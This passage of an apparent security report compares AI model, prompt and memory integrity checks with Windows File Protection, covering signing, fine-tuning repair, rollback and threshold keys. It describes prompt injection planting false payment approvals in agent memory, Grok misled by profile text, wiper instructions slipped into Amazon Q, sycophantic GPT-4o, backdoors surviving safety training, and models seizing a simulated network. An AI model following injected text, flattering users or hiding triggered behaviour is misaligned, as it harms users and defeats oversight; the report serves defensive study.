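These methods require someone to specify the approved text, which nobody can do for an agent's memory. Suppose an agent notes in MEMORY.md that the user prefers trains to planes. The next day, malicious text on a web page causes it to note that the user has approved all future payments. The agent wrote both notes, and both change the file's hash, so a hash check can't show which one is false. A checker that restores yesterday's copy deletes the false note, but also everything true that the agent has learned since. A checker that automatically makes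 each new version the baseline keeps the false note, much as Windows 95 accepted any file with a higher version number.

This explains soul-guardian's default settings. It restores SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which should seldom change, but only raises an alert when MEMORY.md changes. It ignores the memory folder, where the agent may write so often that alerts would be useless. Users can keep dated copies of the memory files and restore one after a problem, but they have to choose which one, because no copy is the approved version.

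Signing each note separately would help a little. The signature could show which program wrote the note and when, so a checker could reject notes the agent didn't write. The note about payments would still pass, because the agent did write it.

If a chatbot lets users save preferences about how it should answer, the company can't publish one correct version for everybody. The baseline for each user can instead be the last version that user saved, and a checker could detect changes made by anyone else. But nobody at the company has reviewed that text. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants and 57,000 user accounts on Lilli, or nearly seven assistants per account. Employees probably wrote the instructions for most of those assistants, in which case no central team could have approved them all.

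Text from users can also change an answer without altering any protected file. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok posted offensive messages about Musk after people put certain text in their X profiles. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), Grok attributed the posts to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A chatbot's explanation of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but this one fits the reports about the profiles. xAI's prompt may have matched the approved version throughout, and users were allowed to edit their own profiles.

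Windows File Protection protected program files and left people's documents alone. That division was easier to make than it is for an AI system, because a saved letter did not normally change how comdlg32.dll worked. An operator can copy part of the division by keeping lasting rules in signed files and presenting memories and profiles to the model as information only. But the model reads all of it as text, and may still follow an instruction it finds in a memory or profile.

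## Fine-tuning, updates and approved versions that are unsafe

An agent's memory has no approved version because it keeps changing. A model that a customer has trained further often lacks one too, because the company that published the original has never seen the result. This is a problem for the fourth condition, that legitimate changes come through a few known channels. Windows system files came almost entirely from Microsoft, but many different people change AI models, most of them on purpose.

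The fifth condition is that the approved version is good. Windows File Protection relied on this, and Microsoft's updates were usually good enough. But AI developers have sometimes approved a version and withdrawn it within days.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. People also merge models by combining the weights of several into one. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is generally not the team that deploys it, and either team, or somebody in between, may change it.

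*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face derived from four small base models. An organisation that picks one often doesn't know how the maker trained it, and has to decide whether to use it, reject it or try to repair it.

Someone fine-tuning a model can verify the base model's signature before starting, as OpenSSF recommends, but the fine-tuned file needs a new signature, usually the fine-tuner's own. The base model's publisher can't vouch for the fine-tuned model and has no approved copy of it to offer if something is wrong.

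The publisher has a copy of the original weights, but restoring them removes all the changes made by fine-tuning, which are what the customer paid for. Windows File Protection could also undo a change that a program needed, but it left the program's own files in place. In a fine-tuned model, the customer's work and the publisher's work are in the same file, so restoring the original erases the customer's work.

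Keeping the fine-tuning in a separate adapter leaves the base file unchanged, so its publisher's signature remains valid. The customer signs the adapter. But the model's behaviour depends on both files, and the publisher has approved only the base file.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning matters for safety mainly because it can change more than the customer intends. It often weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless.

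In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless material from up to five fields and measured how often each refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field. Training on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on broad instruction-following data lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on computer code cut one Llama model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but barely affected a Qwen model.

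Fine-tuning on very few examples can make a model much more likely to give harmful answers. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. It also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training only a small set of extra weights on 100 examples slightly lowered the share of harmful answers, to 2.4%, but using 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

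Other results are less alarming. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), training only a small set of weights could improve safety, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Llama models kept their safety best in that study and Gemma models worst, but Llama models lost more safety than Gemma in Seth and colleagues' tests on code and on broad instruction data. Han and Takahashi's Qwen models answered harmful requests about as safely as their base model on average, but refused far more harmless ones. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore has to test whether it needs repair, because they can't infer this from its type or training data.

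Repair is possible because the fine-tuned model still seems to recognise harmful requests. Guo and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model recognises a harmful request in its middle layers and turns that recognition into a refusal in its last layers. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs the last step. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to return harmful answers to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after 5,000 examples.

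### Adding a safety vector

These findings suggest a different kind of restoration, which leaves the customer's changes in place and tries to bring back the lost behaviour. An early version of it uses simple arithmetic on the weights. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started with a safe model and made a less safe copy by fine-tuning it in the wrong direction. If *A* stands for the weights of the safe model and *U* for those of the less safe copy, the safety vector *v* is the difference:

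*v* = *A* − *U*

To repair a customer's fine-tuned model with weights *F*, they added a fraction *γ* of the vector:

*R* = *F* + *γv*

Suppose one weight is 0.30 in the safe model and 0.26 in the less safe copy, so its entry in the safety vector is 0.04. If fine-tuning moves the weight to 0.35 and *γ* is 0.5, the repaired value is 0.37. Restoring the original file would set it back to 0.30.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned separately on Chinese, Hindi, English, code and mathematics. Averaged over three safety tests, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models where only a small set of weights was trained, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models where all of them were. The 5.1% result also involved randomly discarding some of the fine-tuning changes. Without that step, adding the vector reduced scores on the customers' tasks by about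 2.4% and 0.5% respectively.

The results for two of the models show how this differs from restoring bytes. The harmful answers in the table come from a fourth test, which has 550 questions, and the table uses the basic repair, without the extra step.

| | Original model | After fine-tuning | After adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model: problems solved | 22.7% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
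| Mathematics model: harmful answers | 2.2% | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| Code model: programming tasks solved | 11.6% | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| Code model: harmful answers | 2.2% | 46.4% | 20.9% |

Restoring the original file would return both models to exactly the results in the first column. The safety vector worked better than restoration for the mathematics model, which kept its new skill and became about as safe as it was originally. The code model kept most of its improvement but still gave harmful answers to a fifth of the questions.

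### Repairs since 2024

Later methods are meant to make the vector more precise. *EnchTable* (2025) scales it so that it interferes less with the customer's task, and *LSSF* (2026) extracts a few directions that account for most of the safety effect. *SLDR* (2026) also lists methods that remove suspect weights, retrain on a few safety examples, or steer the model while it answers.

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest recent results. It considers a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, where some customers may deliberately supply harmful training examples. In 12 combinations of model and harmful training data, the original safety vector raised the share of safe answers to 99% once and to no more than about 50% in the others. Making the vector stronger helped, but it also made models worse at their intended tasks. At full strength, it raised one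 malicious customer's model from about 10% safe answers to 74%, but cut an honest customer's score for summarising conversations from 50% to 6%.

TRACE prepares its repair by rehearsing the damage:

1. It trains a copy of the base model for one step on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples.
2. It freezes that copy and trains a small patch, a separate set of weights, to make the copy refuse harmful requests while still doing ordinary tasks.
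3. It goes back to the copy, without the patch, and damages it a little more.
4. It trains the same patch again on the more damaged copy, and repeats the cycle, so that the patch has to work at every stage of the damage.

The company then adds the finished patch, *φ*, to each customer's model, giving *R* = *F* + *φ*. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes for a Llama model, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds. The rehearsal was essential, since only 16% of answers were safe with a patch trained on the undamaged base model alone, and 9% with one trained on the most damaged copy alone.

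Repair raised the share of safe answers from 1–20% to 94–100% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unrepaired model's. A rival method that cuts back the customer's weight changes reached 98% safety on one Llama model, but the model's mathematics score fell from 40% to 2%, so the customer would have lost nearly as much as if the company had restored the original file.

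TRACE has been tried only on clear-cut requests and on models of about this size, and Li and colleagues did not test customers who adapt their training data to defeat the patch. The method also relies on the company keeping the weights private, because anyone who has downloaded a repaired model can subtract the patch or retrain the model.

Fine-tunes that strangers have published are harder to repair as a group. Han and Takahashi's method finds a direction *v* in the base model's activations that separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones. It then changes each chosen block of weights *W* by:

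Δ*W* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

This strengthens the part of the block's output that points along *v*, by 20% when *λ* is 0.2. One patch works for every model from the same base, and an operator can remove it.

The evaluation covered four things: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. Across all four, eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family averaged 4.2 points below the official version, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points, or about 55%. On harmful requests, the models had lost 4.9 points and gained 8.5 with the patch, so they ended up safer than the official version in that respect. They had also lost 9.5 points of general ability, which the patch hardly changed. On the Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36% of the loss, and there was more often a trade-off between better safety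 scores and fewer needless refusals.

Seth and colleagues ran the same tests on several repair methods and likewise found that none was best everywhere. A version of the safety vector raised one mildly affected Llama model's refusal rate from 77.5% to 96.7% in seconds. On a badly affected one, it raised the rate from 13.6% to only 68.0%, while a slower method that trains the model against harmful material reached 99.1%. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) adds that the result depends on both the training method that removed the safety and the one used to try to restore it.

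### How to tell whether a repair has worked

Windows could confirm that it had restored a system file correctly by comparing one hash. A repaired model matches no earlier file, so its owner has to test it with many questions and count the bad answers.

The count depends on the judge. Li and colleagues mostly used safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, which missed 46% of the unsafe examples in Jin and colleagues' test of attested guardrails, but they also tried a language model. For one type of damaged model, before any repair, the classifiers rated at most 10% of answers as safe, while the language model classified 58% as refusals. TRACE worked very well by both measures, so the disagreement doesn't overturn the result, but it shows how far apart two reasonable measurements of the same kind of damage can be. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined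 150 fine-tuned models and found that safety scores also varied, often substantially, with the random seed used in training and the amount of randomness in the answers.

The choice of test questions can matter even more. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. On general tests, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, it stopped refusing altogether, and 95.8% of its answers cited characteristics such as sex or religion as reasons, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning.

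After repair, the assistant refused 97.5% of generally harmful requests, more than the original did. It refused 8.3% of the unfair lending prompts, the same as the original, yet 83.3% of its answers still gave discriminatory reasons. An owner who looked only at the general test would have concluded that the repaired assistant was safer than the original. The lending test also appears to have been small. All its percentages fit a set of 24 prompts, in which case 8.3% is two refusals.

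A repaired model can get a perfect score on a safety test and still give harmful answers in use. If its true rate of harmful answers were 1%, it would give none in a test of 300 requests about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At that 1% rate, a service that received 10,000 harmful requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers a day. This calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but people trying to get harmful answers have a strong reason to try different ones.

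The owner can sign the repaired weights, and can also sign the test report together with the weights' hash. The signed report would show who ran the tests and on which file, but it would not certify that the model is safe. Seth and colleagues decline to treat a higher refusal rate as certification, partly because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly.

### An approved update to GPT-4o

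The fifth condition can fail even when there is only one publisher and nobody has tampered with anything. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed review. OpenAI trained the model with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the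 company decided to trust the automated tests and user trial over the expert testers.

By Sunday, two days after completing the release, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

As with Grok's February prompt, a signed baseline would have listed the faulty version as correct. Automatic restoration could also have undone OpenAI's fixes. If the checker had treated the Sunday night prompt as an unapproved change, it would have restored the old prompt, and on Monday it would have replaced the earlier, better model with the flattering one. To prevent this, OpenAI would first have had to approve a new baseline, adding a step that could go wrong in an emergency.

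The remedy was still a kind of restoration, since OpenAI put back a version it had kept. But people had to notice the problem, judge it serious and choose which version to restore.

### Unwanted instructions in an official release

OpenAI knew what it was releasing, though it misjudged the effects. Three months later, a release from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, contained something that nobody there had meant to include.

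Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an outsider put malicious code into the extension's public source code, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), based on 404 Media's reporting, describes the addition as destructive instructions for the AI itself. By the time that version came out on 17 July, programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions, though the total for 1.84.0 must have been smaller.

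AWS found that the code reached users but could not run because of a syntax error. The company replaced the credentials involved, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and issued version 1.85.0. In a bulletin first published on 23 July, it told everyone to stop using the earlier version.

The attacker's mistake protected the users of version 1.84.0. A signature would not have helped, because it would have correctly shown that the release came from AWS. If a user had spotted the instructions and deleted them, the file would no longer have matched the official one, and a restoring program would have put the instructions back.

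In the bulletin, AWS also published the hash of the bad version so that customers could search for copies of it. A Windows catalogue lists only approved files, and a file missing from it might be wrong for many reasons. A list of withdrawn versions identifies files that were once approved and no longer are. An AI operator who relies on signed manifests needs a similar list, because an old signature stays valid even after the signer stops approving the version.

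### Behaviour planted during training

Reviewers could at least read the text in the Amazon Q release. Weights are much harder to inspect, and someone who influences a model's training might give it a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security flaws when it gave the next. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the behaviour. One kind, which trains a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer revealed the behaviour.

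The experiment shows that a developer could test a model with planted behaviour, find nothing wrong and sign it in good faith. It doesn't show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how many published models contain it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also warns that backdoored models can pass standard safety evaluations, and looks for the planted behaviour by comparing internal activations instead of answers.

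Detection has improved somewhat. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces groups of prompts that resemble the hidden trigger. For one model that misbehaved when a prompt began with a deployment marker, the top group consisted of phrases about being deployed. None of these phrases set off the behaviour, so an investigator would have a strong hint but still have to work out what it meant. Success on models with known planted behaviour also can't prove that another model has none.

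Researchers judge the repairs for fine-tuned models by how the model answers ordinary harmful requests. Those requests wouldn't normally activate a planted behaviour, so good results are little evidence that a repair has removed one.

Restoring exact bytes works much better, provided the change came after signing. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, added hidden behaviour to a large released model by changing 0.019% of its parameters. Comparing the model with the reference files detects such a change before the model loads, and an operator can replace the altered weights without knowing what they do. If the behaviour was already there when the developer signed the model, restoration preserves it, just as it would preserve earlier tampering in a compressed copy.

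### What a signature still makes possible

Signing doesn't guarantee a model's quality, but when a model misbehaves, checking its files against the signed manifest can rule out many people and systems as the source of the fault. If the files match, the fault was probably there when the model was signed, or it lies in something the manifest doesn't cover. If they don't match, investigators should look at what happened after signing.

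The reply is right, although the signature may show only where to start searching. In the Amazon Q case, it would have led investigators to AWS's release process, and they would then have needed the source code's history to find the outsider's change.

Signed records also let a developer return to a known version. OpenAI could end the GPT-4o episode in about a day because it still had the previous model and knew how that model behaved in use. Without reliable records, a company might have to guess which of several similar files had been live the week before. But going back only helps if the earlier version lacks the fault. A behaviour planted early in training could be in every version the developer has kept, and restoring an older version may bring back weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

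Approval can also require a model to pass safety tests. The software that Seth and colleagues released includes a gate that lets a repaired model through only if it meets set safety thresholds, and it stores each release so an operator can restore an earlier one. A gate like this would probably have stopped their credit-risk assistant if it had included the lending test. It would have let the April version of GPT-4o through, because OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy. The company has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release.

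Going back is more complicated for fine-tuned models. Suppose a developer finds a serious fault in a base model and publishes a corrected one. The thousands of models that other people have derived from the original still contain the fault, and the developer may not know who runs them. If each derived model's manifest recorded the hash of its base, the owners could at least find out that they were affected. They could then repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model, or add their original weight changes to the corrected model's weights. Adding the changes takes seconds, but it produces another set of untested weights.

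## Whether the cache and the catalogue can be trusted

The sixth condition is that the cache, the catalogue and the checker are harder to alter than the live file. Windows 2000 met this condition well enough against careless installers, but not against Code Red II, which switched the checker off. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it still had the earlier version and could tell the two apart. If an intruder had altered the stored copy, or the record of which copy was approved, going back could have made things worse.

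The cache needs less protection than the manifest or the checker, as long as the checker compares each spare copy with the signed manifest before restoring it. Someone who alters the copies can then leave the operator without a good one, which is serious, but can't get a bad one installed. Someone who can replace the manifest or the checker can make a bad classifier pass as the approved one.

### The regress argument

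A general argument suggests that no arrangement of checkers can ever be enough:

1. A checker can tell that a file has changed only by comparing it with a reference, such as a hash in a manifest.
2. The reference and the checker are on some machine, where somebody could alter them.
3. Whoever can alter the live file, the reference and the checker together can make all three agree, and then nobody notices the change.
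4. The reference and the checker therefore need a guard. The guard needs a reference of its own, so the first three steps apply to it as well.

By default, soul-guardian keeps its baseline in the agent's workspace, so it fails at the third step. Adding a second tool in the same workspace to check the baseline would not fix this, because an intruder could edit that tool too.

The argument shows that some last component has no guard and that everybody has to take it on trust. It would show that guards are useless only if one party could reach everything, as its third step requires. Each link in the chain also tends to be easier to protect than the one before, because it is smaller or changes less often. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1 TB, while its SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes. The manifest that contains the hash changes with every release, but the public key that verifies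 the manifest can be another 32 bytes and may stay the same for years.

Engineers can answer the argument by ending the chain in something hard to change, such as the Windows installation CD, or by spreading the trust over parties who are unlikely to fail together.

### Ending the chain below the operating system

The best-known guidance on ending the chain concerns firmware, the software built into a device, such as the code that starts a computer before the operating system loads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the final version of its guidelines, SP 800-193, in May 2018. According to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), the guidelines cover preventing unauthorised changes, detecting any that still occur, and recovering from them.

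Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft of that document, describes a separate root of trust for each job:

- The root of trust for update holds the public keys and the program that verifies signatures, and it rejects new firmware that lacks a valid signature.
- The root of trust for detection checks the firmware before the device runs it.
- The root of trust for recovery obtains a good copy and puts it back.

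Windows File Protection did similar jobs from inside the operating system. Under the draft, software running in or under the operating system must not be able to interfere with the roots of trust.

The draft also has requirements for recovery images, firmware's equivalent of the cached file. An image's protection should be independent of the running firmware, so that one successful attack doesn't compromise both. If the image is on the device, only a signed update or a person physically at the machine may replace it. If the device fetches the image from elsewhere, it must verify the signature before restoring. Backups of settings must be protected at least as well as the settings in use, and preferably better.

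Another rule forbids a device from relying on a policy stored among its settings to recover those settings, since the policy may be damaged too. An agent has the same problem if it schedules its integrity check in HEARTBEAT.md, which is one of the files that the check covers.

Regenscheid acknowledges that the chain ends in a root of trust, which everybody has to trust to behave correctly because nobody can detect it when it doesn't. A manufacturer can make the root permanent, for example by storing its code in read-only memory, but then nobody can repair a fault in it. The manufacturer can instead allow changes and verify each one first, which makes the root easier to fix but also gives attackers a target.

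The last link in a chain of trust can be small, as in Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the design, the chip holds a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public keys in fuses, which are tiny components that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. Other fuses cancel individual keys and record a minimum firmware version.

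A chain of checks can verify the weights of a trillion-parameter model even though the model is too large for a chip's protected memory. The hardware can verify the firmware, the firmware can verify the operating system, and the operating system can verify a checker that hashes the weights and compares them against a signed manifest. An operator can arrange most of this on its own servers, but if it rents servers, it has to trust the cloud company for the first checks in the chain.

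### Requiring several signatures

Hardware doesn't help if somebody steals the signing key, because the chip will accept any manifest signed with that key. Threshold signing reduces this risk by giving several people a key each and requiring a minimum number of signatures. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates safely, supports threshold signing for all its signing roles and says that the keys at the top of the hierarchy should be offline. Repeated signatures from the same key count only once toward the minimum.

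Suppose a company has five keyholders and requires three signatures. If an attacker has a 0.05 chance of getting each key, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting at least three is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five keys are stolen. With a single key, the chance of a forged approval would be 0.05, so the threshold makes forgery about 43 times less likely.

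Nearly all of this gain depends on the keys being compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single insider or intruder gets all five keys at once, and the separate risks are slightly lower, so that the total risk to each key is still 5%. The chance that an attacker gets three or more keys is then about 1.06%, nine times what it was.

| Signatures required | Keys the company can lose and still sign | Chance of a forged approval, independent keys | Chance with a 1% shared route |
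|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

In the last column, requiring a fourth or fifth signature adds almost no security and makes the company more likely to lose the ability to sign. The company would do better to look for a single weakness that exposes several keys. All five people may sign on laptops that the same IT team administers, or use the same model of security token with the same flaw. If one administrator account controls every machine that holds a key, an attacker who takes over that account can sign with all of the keys.

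The signers can also make the same mistake even when their keys are safe. If all five approve a release by reading a summary from the same build server, an intruder on that server can get them to sign a bad hash. Five signatures on the faulty Amazon Q release would have been no better than one unless somebody had looked at the code.

If an attacker steals fewer keys than the threshold, the company can replace them. Under The Update Framework, a new list of top-level keys needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones, so a client can follow the change. If an attacker steals enough keys to meet the threshold, the specification advises assuming that the affected machines have malware on them, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. The threshold is configurable, and the specification's example file sets it to 1 for every role.

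### Publishing every approval

If threshold signing happens inside one company, outsiders still have to trust that company. A public transparency log lets them see what it has approved. The operator can add entries to the log, but any later change or deletion is detectable. Such logs usually rely on a hash tree, like the one Gan and Ghodsi use for weights. The operator can prove that a manifest is among a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, from which anyone can recompute the single hash at the top of the tree. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

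A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people. Observers can catch this by comparing the top hashes they received, so the log works only if some of them make the comparison.

Apple uses a log of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for an iPhone to process itself. According to Apple's description of the service, published in 2024, it works like this:

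1. Apple records the measurements (hashes) of each production software release in a public log, and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect.
2. A server produces an attestation of the software it has loaded.
3. The phone sends a request only to servers whose attested software is in the log.

xAI's published Grok prompts lack the third step. Apple could still release something harmful, because it designs the chips and writes and signs the software. But the public log makes it hard for Apple, or anyone who stole its signing key, to give one person's phone a special release in secret.

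AI developers could log their manifests without revealing the weights, which nobody can work out from a hash. But somebody could guess the text of a short system prompt and test the guess against the published hash, so the developer would have to hash the prompt together with a secret random value.

### Old files with valid signatures

All these measures address authenticity, meaning whether the right people approved some bytes, but not freshness, meaning whether those bytes are the version they approve of now. A rollback attack exploits this gap by substituting an older version that was once approved.

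Suppose version 7 of a safety classifier misses a certain kind of harmful request and version 8 catches it. An intruder puts version 7 back, together with the manifest that the company signed for it. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, so the intruder doesn't need to forge anything or steal a key. If the checker accepts any validly signed manifest, it will even repair version 7 when a disk error damages it.

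To notice the swap, the checker needs a record of the newest version that the intruder can't edit. Small devices often keep this record in a hardware counter that only goes up. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* explains that on a chip without a trusted counter, if the program that starts the device can't protect its version record from the software it starts, that software could replace the current version with a valid but older one.

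SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) describes how, in 2023, malware called BlackLotus replaced the program that starts Windows with an older version. This got it past Secure Boot, which is supposed to allow only approved software to start, even on fully updated machines. Microsoft then strengthened Secure Boot, but SafeBreach researcher Alon Leviev later examined the rest of Windows and found nothing to stop downgrades there.

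On a fully updated machine, Leviev replaced libraries, drivers and the core of the operating system with genuine older versions, which brought back faults that Microsoft had already fixed. Windows reported that it was fully up to date, though it could no longer install new updates, and its recovery and scanning tools found nothing wrong. Each older component had once been the approved version, so a checker using the catalogue from that time would have protected it from replacement.

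Leviev started with administrator rights, and Microsoft usually reasons that little can be defended from someone who has them. But the downgrades also reached the Secure Kernel, which Microsoft does promise to protect from administrators. Microsoft issued two advisories when Leviev presented the work in August 2024, and released fixes over the following months. It also published a policy that blocks old versions of the isolated components. Administrators had to turn the policy on themselves, and Microsoft warned that a machine with the policy locked in might not start if someone later reverted it to an earlier version of Windows.

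SC Media later reported that an administrator could still bring back a patched flaw elsewhere in Windows, because Microsoft didn't count that as crossing a security boundary. So for most components, protection against downgrades depends on keeping intruders from gaining administrator rights.

### Version numbers and expiry dates

The Update Framework deals with freshness by dividing the signed information among four roles:

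- The root role lists the keys that clients should trust for the other roles.
- The targets role lists the hashes of approved files.
- The snapshot role lists the current version number of each targets list, so an attacker can't combine lists from different dates.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement, renewed often, that identifies the current snapshot.

Each signed list has a version number and an expiry date. A client refuses a list with a lower version number than the one it already trusts, which stops a rollback. It also refuses an expired list, which stops a freeze attack. The Update Framework defines a freeze attack as one in which an attacker keeps presenting files the client has already seen, so that the client doesn't detect a newer version.

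The expiry dates may matter more for AI systems than the version numbers. An operator that adds servers when traffic rises starts many of them with no record of version 8. A new server will accept version 7 unless it can read a trusted counter somewhere else or the old statement has expired. If the operator issues a new statement every day and each statement lasts two days, a new server can't be more than about two days out of date, as long as its clock is right and nobody has stolen the timestamp key.

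That key has to be online because a machine uses it every day, which makes it the easiest to steal. The specification limits the damage by giving the key very little authority. A thief can't use it to approve a new file, and can only hide newer versions until the other lists expire.

Attackers can also exploit version numbers. In a fast-forward attack, someone who has broken into the repository raises the numbers so high that clients reject every later genuine update as too old. Clients can recover by discarding the remembered numbers when the operator replaces the keys.

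Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* refers to the regular renewals as heartbeats, calls them "by far the most controversial part" of the framework, and notes that the threat they address is fairly narrow. Somebody has to keep a signing service running even when nothing has changed, and if it is down for long enough, clients can't tell the outage from an attack. That may be a nuisance for a small software project, but a company serving a model to millions of people already has staff watching its servers around the clock, so the extra work seems modest.

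### Going back on purpose

A strict ban on older versions would have stopped OpenAI from restoring the earlier GPT-4o. Regenscheid recognises the same need to restore older versions in firmware, where rollback can be the way to recover from an update that doesn't work, but the draft forbids unauthorised rollback to a version with a known weakness.

The Update Framework lets an operator return to an older model because its version numbers belong to the signed manifests, not to the files. Suppose manifest 41 lists a good model and manifest 42 lists a faulty one. The operator can re-approve the good model by signing manifest 43 with the same hashes as manifest 41. Every client accepts manifest 43 because its number is higher, and the old model is restored. An intruder who has manifest 41 but not the signing key can't do this.

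But gathering three signatures outside working hours takes time, and the faulty model keeps answering people while the keyholders do it. They could prepare by signing a short list of earlier versions that the engineer on duty may restore using a separate key. The Update Framework already allows one role to delegate limited authority to another. Someone who stole the engineer's key could restore only the versions on that list, all of which the keyholders still consider safe enough.

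The list also needs a minimum version. Caliptra's fuses set one for firmware, and a manufacturer doesn't have to raise it with every release. An AI operator could likewise raise the minimum only when it learns that older versions have a serious weakness, such as a classifier that misses a newly discovered attack. A version that is merely slower or less polite can stay available. Each component needs its own minimum, because otherwise an operator that restores last month's model might also restore last month's classifier.

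### One intruder on one network

The Windows cache was normally on the same disk as the live files. A company today would more likely keep its spare copies on another server, though often one on the same network and run by the same administrators. Recent tests suggest that this arrangement is becoming weak.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test so far, with no planted way in. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the company does sensitive commercial research and divides its network into corporate, management and research parts, with a dedicated workstation for administrators. The models began with a connection to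 the network but no login for its Windows systems, and their goal was administrative control of the research part.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

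The institute attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was there to respond to the attack. As Zorz reports, a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was small and used no cloud services. It also ran without the Windows feature that isolates secrets from the rest of the system, which is the sort of protection a signing key would need. Nobody asked a model to forge a signature or alter a copy in offline storage, and the results don't show that one could.

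They do bear on a cache that the same administrators control. An intruder with administrative control of the research network could probably alter the live weights, delete the spare copies and stop the checker in one intrusion. The division into three parts did not keep the models out. At $168 a run, an attacker can afford to try every keyholder's laptop, which makes it less plausible that five keys on one company's network would fail independently.

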